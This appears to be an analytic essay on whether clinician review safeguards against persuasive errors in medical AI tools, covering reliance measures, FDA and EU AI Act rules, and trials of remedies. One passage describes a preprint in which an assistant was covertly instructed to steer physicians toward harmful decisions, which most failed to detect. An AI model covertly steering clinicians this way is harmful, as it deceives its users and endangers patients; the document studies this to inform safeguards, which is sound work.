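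Clinicians' answers to written cases may not predict what they do in practice. A participant in a trial can't examine the patient again or call a colleague, and no one is harmed if the answer is wrong. These differences could make people either more or less resistant than they would be at work, so researchers can't correct for them with a simple adjustment. Hospitals could collect better evidence by recording clinicians' views before they open the tool, as Pesapane and colleagues recommend for radiologists, and comparing their answers before and after using it with the patient's eventual diagnosis. RAIR and RSR still couldn't be calculated for some treatment decisions, because those decisions have no single right answer.

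There is also little agreement on which measures are best. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews several approaches, including RAIR and RSR, and finds limited research on whether they are valid across fields. This is a good reason to publish the counts behind each percentage, so that others can calculate the measures they prefer.

### Results that would justify calling a tool resistant

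No single score is enough, but the following results together would make a strong case:

1. Clinicians accept wrong answers no more often with the explanation than without it, within a small margin that the researchers set in advance.
2. RAIR is at least as high with the explanation as without it, so the tool has not achieved resistance by being easy to ignore.
3. The explanation does not make clinicians more confident in wrong final answers.
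4. Harm-weighted errors are lower with the tool than without it, and harmful reversals are rare in the cases where they would do most damage.
5. The results hold for less experienced clinicians and across many different wrong answers, and a study in ordinary practice finds the same pattern.

For the first result, the whole confidence interval has to lie within the margin. A non-significant difference is not enough. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the rates at which people overrode wrong advice were 40.0% and 37.7%, a non-significant difference, but the confidence interval is compatible with explanations lowering the rate to about 31%. A trial with a 5-point margin would need roughly as many cases as one designed to detect a 5-point fall.

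The tool should also pass the cheaper tests before a trial begins. Its confidence should be well calibrated, and its flip rate should be close to the variation between identical runs. These tests can reveal a problem early, but they can't show how clinicians will respond.

A developer could then reasonably call the tested version resistant to persuasive error for the kinds of questions and clinicians in the trial. A new underlying model could produce different mistakes or more persuasive arguments for them, so the developer would need to test the tool again. Running stored cases with known answers would quickly show which mistakes had changed, and a smaller trial could focus on those.

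## Whether review by a clinician is a sufficient safeguard

A hospital that adopts a tool without that kind of evidence is relying on its clinicians to catch the tool's mistakes. Much regulation relies on them too. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The clinician sees the basis of the advice.
2. The clinician can judge whether that basis supports the advice.
3. The clinician notices when the advice is wrong.
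4. The clinician then does something better.

If all four hold, wrong advice should rarely reach a patient. But all four have to hold for the same piece of advice. Suppose a tool gives 100 wrong answers, and each premise holds 90% of the time when the ones before it do. Clinicians would stop about 66 of the wrong answers (0.9⁴) and let 34 through. The 90% is invented, and real clinicians also reject some wrong answers without reading the reasons, because they prefer their own answers. Still, review can miss many errors even when each premise usually holds.

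### What the US guidance asks of a tool

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the advice helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's commentary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the current version, which the FDA issued on 29 January.

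Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- Its developer intends it to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

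Software that analyzes mammograms therefore remains a medical device, however well its output is explained. A text tool like the one in the chest-pain case could be exempt.

For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show the clinician what is known and unknown about the patient, including any missing data. These recommendations are not binding, so developers can take another approach if it still allows independent review, which the law requires for the exemption.

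The FDA does not accept that clinicians can independently review advice for urgent decisions, because they are unlikely to have time. A tool designed to guide anticoagulation in an emergency department would probably still count as a medical device. The status of a general clinical search tool that a physician uses for an urgent decision is less clear, because the criterion depends on the developer's intended use. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical.

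The guidance mostly concerns what a tool discloses. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, but it does not ask every developer to show that clinicians reject wrong answers. Developers have an incentive to provide reasons and sources because these help a tool qualify for the exemption, but they also made wrong advice more persuasive in several of the experiments described earlier. The FDA's request that tools disclose unknowns and missing data would offset some of this effect if developers took it seriously.

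### What Article 14 asks of a tool

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design any system the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). They must also supply it in a way that enables its overseers to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*).

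These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the new deadline for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The duties may change again before then, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the EU's device regulations the main framework for these products, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

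A developer could satisfy the clause on automation bias by warning users about it, without proving that the warning works. But the general duty is for oversight to be effective, so a regulator could interpret the requirements more strictly and ask for evidence that oversight works.

Neither the EU nor the US rules treat clinicians as infallible or rely on them alone. High-risk systems in the EU must also meet requirements for risk management and accuracy, and the FDA can require clearance or approval before a device goes on sale. The argument that clinician review is a sufficient safeguard therefore matters most for the tools that the US exempts.

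### Seeing the basis and judging it

The evidence in earlier sections weakens the first two premises. Clinicians who thought aloud while using a chat tool mostly scanned its output for something that confirmed their view. The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Even a careful reader can't find a contrary study that the tool never cited. Most questions from emergency physicians also fall outside their specialty.

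In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 14 of 43 physicians asked the AI nothing further after receiving its second opinion, yet all 14 changed at least one answer. They weren't necessarily careless, because the tool had already shown them a critique of each diagnosis. But clinicians who can question the basis of an AI's advice may not do so.

### Whether training helps clinicians notice errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of doctors with substantial training in AI, who should be good at spotting its errors if awareness of automation bias protects clinicians. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

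Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. One group of 22 received the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

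| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the reasoning score would have fallen by about 28 points on the three flawed cases, and the share of correct first choices by about 37 points.

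Part of the gap may have arisen because the second group got flawed recommendations in place of helpful ones. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't separate the loss of good advice from the harm done by bad advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course might have prevented an even larger loss, but it did not fully protect physicians. Twenty hours is far more instruction than a warning about automation bias would provide, so the result is a good reason to doubt that awareness alone is enough.

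### Whether clinicians learn from outcomes

A clinician who misses an error in a single case might still learn over time that a tool is unreliable, because patients don't respond as it predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) through two experiments, with 105 and 118 people who reported that they were physicians.

The participants treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, participants saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery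 rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients who received the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who received the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
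| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the false label led participants to withhold a useful drug from patients. The average participant treated about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity, which meant about five fewer recoveries. In the second, participants thought that a useless drug worked and that it worked better in the patients the AI had favoured.

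Following the label also limited what participants could learn. In the first experiment, the average participant left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. But this can't explain the ratings for "low sensitivity" patients in the second experiment, because the average participant treated about 11 of them and left 19 untreated, and the treated and untreated patients recovered at about the same rate.

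Some participants may have misunderstood the scale and rated how often treated patients recovered, instead of how much the drug added. Treated patients recovered 70% of the time in both experiments, close to the ratings for the "high sensitivity" group. This could explain why the ratings were so high overall, but not the gap of about 20 points between the two labels, because treated patients recovered equally often under both.

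Vinas and colleagues also consider a more charitable explanation, that it may have been reasonable for participants to defer to the AI because they knew nothing about the disease or the drug and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. That is a fair defence of how they treated the first few patients, but a weaker one of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

The AI gave a label without reasons, so the experiments measured automation bias rather than persuasive error. Real doctors have patient histories, colleagues and prior knowledge to draw on. But they get slower and less clear feedback than the on-screen message that followed every decision in the experiments, which would make a bad tool harder to recognise from its results.

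### Whether experts notice deliberate steering

The largest of these studies, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026, preprint), tested 225 physicians from 42 countries in their shared field, the care of patients with critical brain injuries and illnesses. Each physician made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from an AI model. The physicians did not know that the model had instructions to steer them towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. Experts had agreed on both sets of options in advance.

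| Result | Assistant aligned with correct options | Assistant told to steer towards harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

Experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

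The experiment measured deliberate manipulation. An assistant that makes an accidental error does not keep defending it across a series of decisions, so the 49% does not measure how often physicians follow such errors. The 2% comes from an unusually favourable comparison, because the aligned assistant had instructions to promote answers that experts had already approved. An ordinary assistant would not know those answers.

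The result matters for security because it is strong evidence that a hospital could not count on its specialists to notice if someone tampered with a clinical tool or instructed it to favour a product. Evidence on whether expertise protects against ordinary errors has to come from other studies, such as the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it.

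### Whether doubt leads to a better decision

Noticing a problem helps the patient only if the clinician then makes a better decision, and clinicians sometimes doubt answers that are correct. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors who used image-reading software to examine Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Of all the changes they made to their decisions, 9% went from right to wrong even though the AI was correct, and experienced examiners were more likely to make such changes.

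The software was not a language model, so the figures may not carry over to written advice. But clinicians who become more suspicious of a tool in general will probably reject more of its right answers along with the wrong ones. Any remedy for persuasive error therefore takes time and leads clinicians to reject some correct advice. Researchers can use the measures of reliance described earlier to track how much correct advice is rejected, provided they report right and wrong advice separately.

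### Recording one's own answer first

The most common proposal is for clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made little difference to overall scores (3.0 points in favour of seeing the AI first, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6).

The trial can't show whether committing to an answer before seeing the AI's opinion protects clinicians from wrong advice, because the researchers did not deliberately include any. Committing first did not prevent all harm, since scores fell in a few cases after physicians saw the AI's opinion, nearly always by one point out of four. Other evidence for committing first is weak. Final accuracy barely depended on the order in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, and heat maps made far more difference than order in the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues.

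Physicians took slightly longer when they answered before the AI did, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI went first, but the difference was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew from 57 to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra minute or minute and a half per case is manageable in a planned consultation but harder to find in a crowded emergency department.

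It is less certain whether answering first makes physicians reject good advice. Those who answered first did worse on final diagnoses and next steps, perhaps because some kept their own answer when the AI offered a better one. But the AI also tended to repeat their suggestions, so it may have offered them a better answer less often. A hospital could avoid this repetition by recording the clinician's answer without passing it to the tool.

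### Warnings that prompt a second look

A better-supported remedy is to warn clinicians about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each worked through six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

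Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is direct evidence that a warning can improve decisions when some of the advice is wrong. But the errors were planted, and planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than mistakes the tool makes itself. Models trained on similar material can share the same misconceptions, in which case the light would be green even though the advice was wrong. The physicians also received both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything.

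A simpler approach is to make clinicians decide explicitly whether to trust each AI diagnosis. The small trial described earlier, with ten physicians in each group, found no benefit from this. The traffic light may work better because it shows clinicians which answers to doubt, whereas asking them to decide gives them no new information.

The 7.6-point gain combines cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice, so it does not show how much correct advice physicians refused. For illustration, suppose a tool gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the light flags 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. If each flag takes two minutes to deal with, the 160 flags take 5 hours and 20 minutes. If clinicians correct half of the flagged wrong answers and refuse a fifth of the flagged right ones, they correct 35 mistakes and lose 18 good answers. This may be an excellent trade-off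 when the mistakes are dangerous, but not when they are trivial. Clinicians could also learn to ignore the light if false alarms are frequent.

### Showing the case against the answer

A tool could present the findings that count against its answer as prominently as those that support it. Everett and colleagues customised GPT-4 to do a version of this. It listed the physician's diagnoses next to its own, marked where the two lists agreed and disagreed, and gave the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

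Physicians in both groups did better with this system than physicians without AI. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, which used the same cases and scoring, an unmodified language model had produced no significant improvement. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the customised design. The comparison is suggestive, but it is between two separate trials. About 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later trial, and experience alone could have improved the later results. Both groups in the later trial also had access to the critiques, so the trial could not measure how much the critiques contributed.

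The system also failed to show the joint analysis in 10% of cases when physicians answered first. In one conversation, it described a patient's temperature of 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold, as a fever and corrected itself only after the physician objected.

Reading a hundred-word opposing case takes about half a minute, so it adds little time unless the clinician follows up the objections. It could do more harm by leading clinicians to reject good advice. A model that can argue fluently for a wrong answer can also argue fluently against a right one, and a clinician may abandon a good diagnosis as a result. None of the trials discussed here measured this by randomly assigning clinicians to see or not see the opposing case for both right and wrong advice.

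Counterarguments also can't include facts the tool doesn't have, such as the pain between the man's shoulder blades in the chest-pain case. A list of findings that would change the answer could prompt the physician to ask about them. The FDA similarly recommends showing what is unknown about the patient.

### Withholding reasons when the tool is unsure

If persuasive explanations do the most harm when the answer is wrong, a tool could leave them out when its confidence is low. Khanna and colleagues proposed withholding explanations from more able clinicians, but their experiment did not test withholding them according to the tool's confidence.

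Their figures (a gain of 6.3 points from reasons when the advice was right, and a loss of 4.9 when it was wrong) still allow a rough estimate. If p is the chance that the advice is right, and a point lost does h times as much harm as a point gained does good, reasons are worth showing when:

p > 4.9h / (6.3 + 4.9h)

If gains and losses matter equally, the tool should show its reasons whenever its answer has more than a 44% chance of being right, which includes some answers that are slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If losses matter four times as much as gains, the threshold rises to 76%.

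Suppose 200 of the tool's answers are uncertain, and 120 of those are right. Withholding the reasons would forgo a gain of 120 × 6.3 = 756 points of probability on the right answers and prevent a loss of 80 × 4.9 = 392 points on the wrong ones. The policy would be worthwhile only if a lost point did nearly twice as much harm as a gained point did good. This assumes that reasons have the same effect on uncertain answers as on the rest, which may not be true.

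Clinicians would spend less time reading, but might spend more looking for reasons elsewhere. The remedy also conflicts with the FDA's fourth criterion, because a clinician who can't see the basis of a recommendation can't review it. A developer could avoid this conflict by withholding the recommendation too, or by replacing the argument with the relevant patient data and links to the guidelines. Like any confidence threshold, either approach depends on good calibration.

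### The reply that clinicians do better overall

Defenders of these tools can reply that review doesn't have to be perfect, because clinicians who use AI often make better decisions on average than those who don't. A trial published in September 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, supports this. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons, and questions to ask.

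Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. Their list included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

Physicians working without the assistant were not allowed to consult any reference, which favoured the assistant in the comparison. The cases were deliberately difficult. The improvement in the accuracy of the first listed diagnosis, from 47.8% to 57.0%, was not statistically significant. Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations. Even so, the trial is consistent with the gains that Everett and colleagues found, and its physicians had to question a patient instead of reading a finished case.

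The reply is a good answer to the claim that persuasive errors make these tools worse than having no tools. If the gains hold up in practice, a hospital that refused the tools because of their errors would misdiagnose more patients than one that used them.

But the reply does not show that review works. An assistant that is usually right can raise average accuracy even if clinicians never catch its mistakes. Accuracy rose in this trial despite signs that physicians may have followed some of the assistant's wrong suggestions. The average gain also doesn't help a hospital decide whether to add a warning light or a list of missing facts to the tool. To decide that, the hospital would need to compare the tool with and without the addition, rather than compare the tool with no tool.

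Some safeguards don't depend on the clinician noticing a flaw in the explanation. A hospital could require staff to ask about signs of a torn aorta before they give an anticoagulant for chest pain, whatever the tool recommends. Asking would take a few seconds, and staff would have uncovered the missing fact even if the physician had found the explanation entirely convincing.
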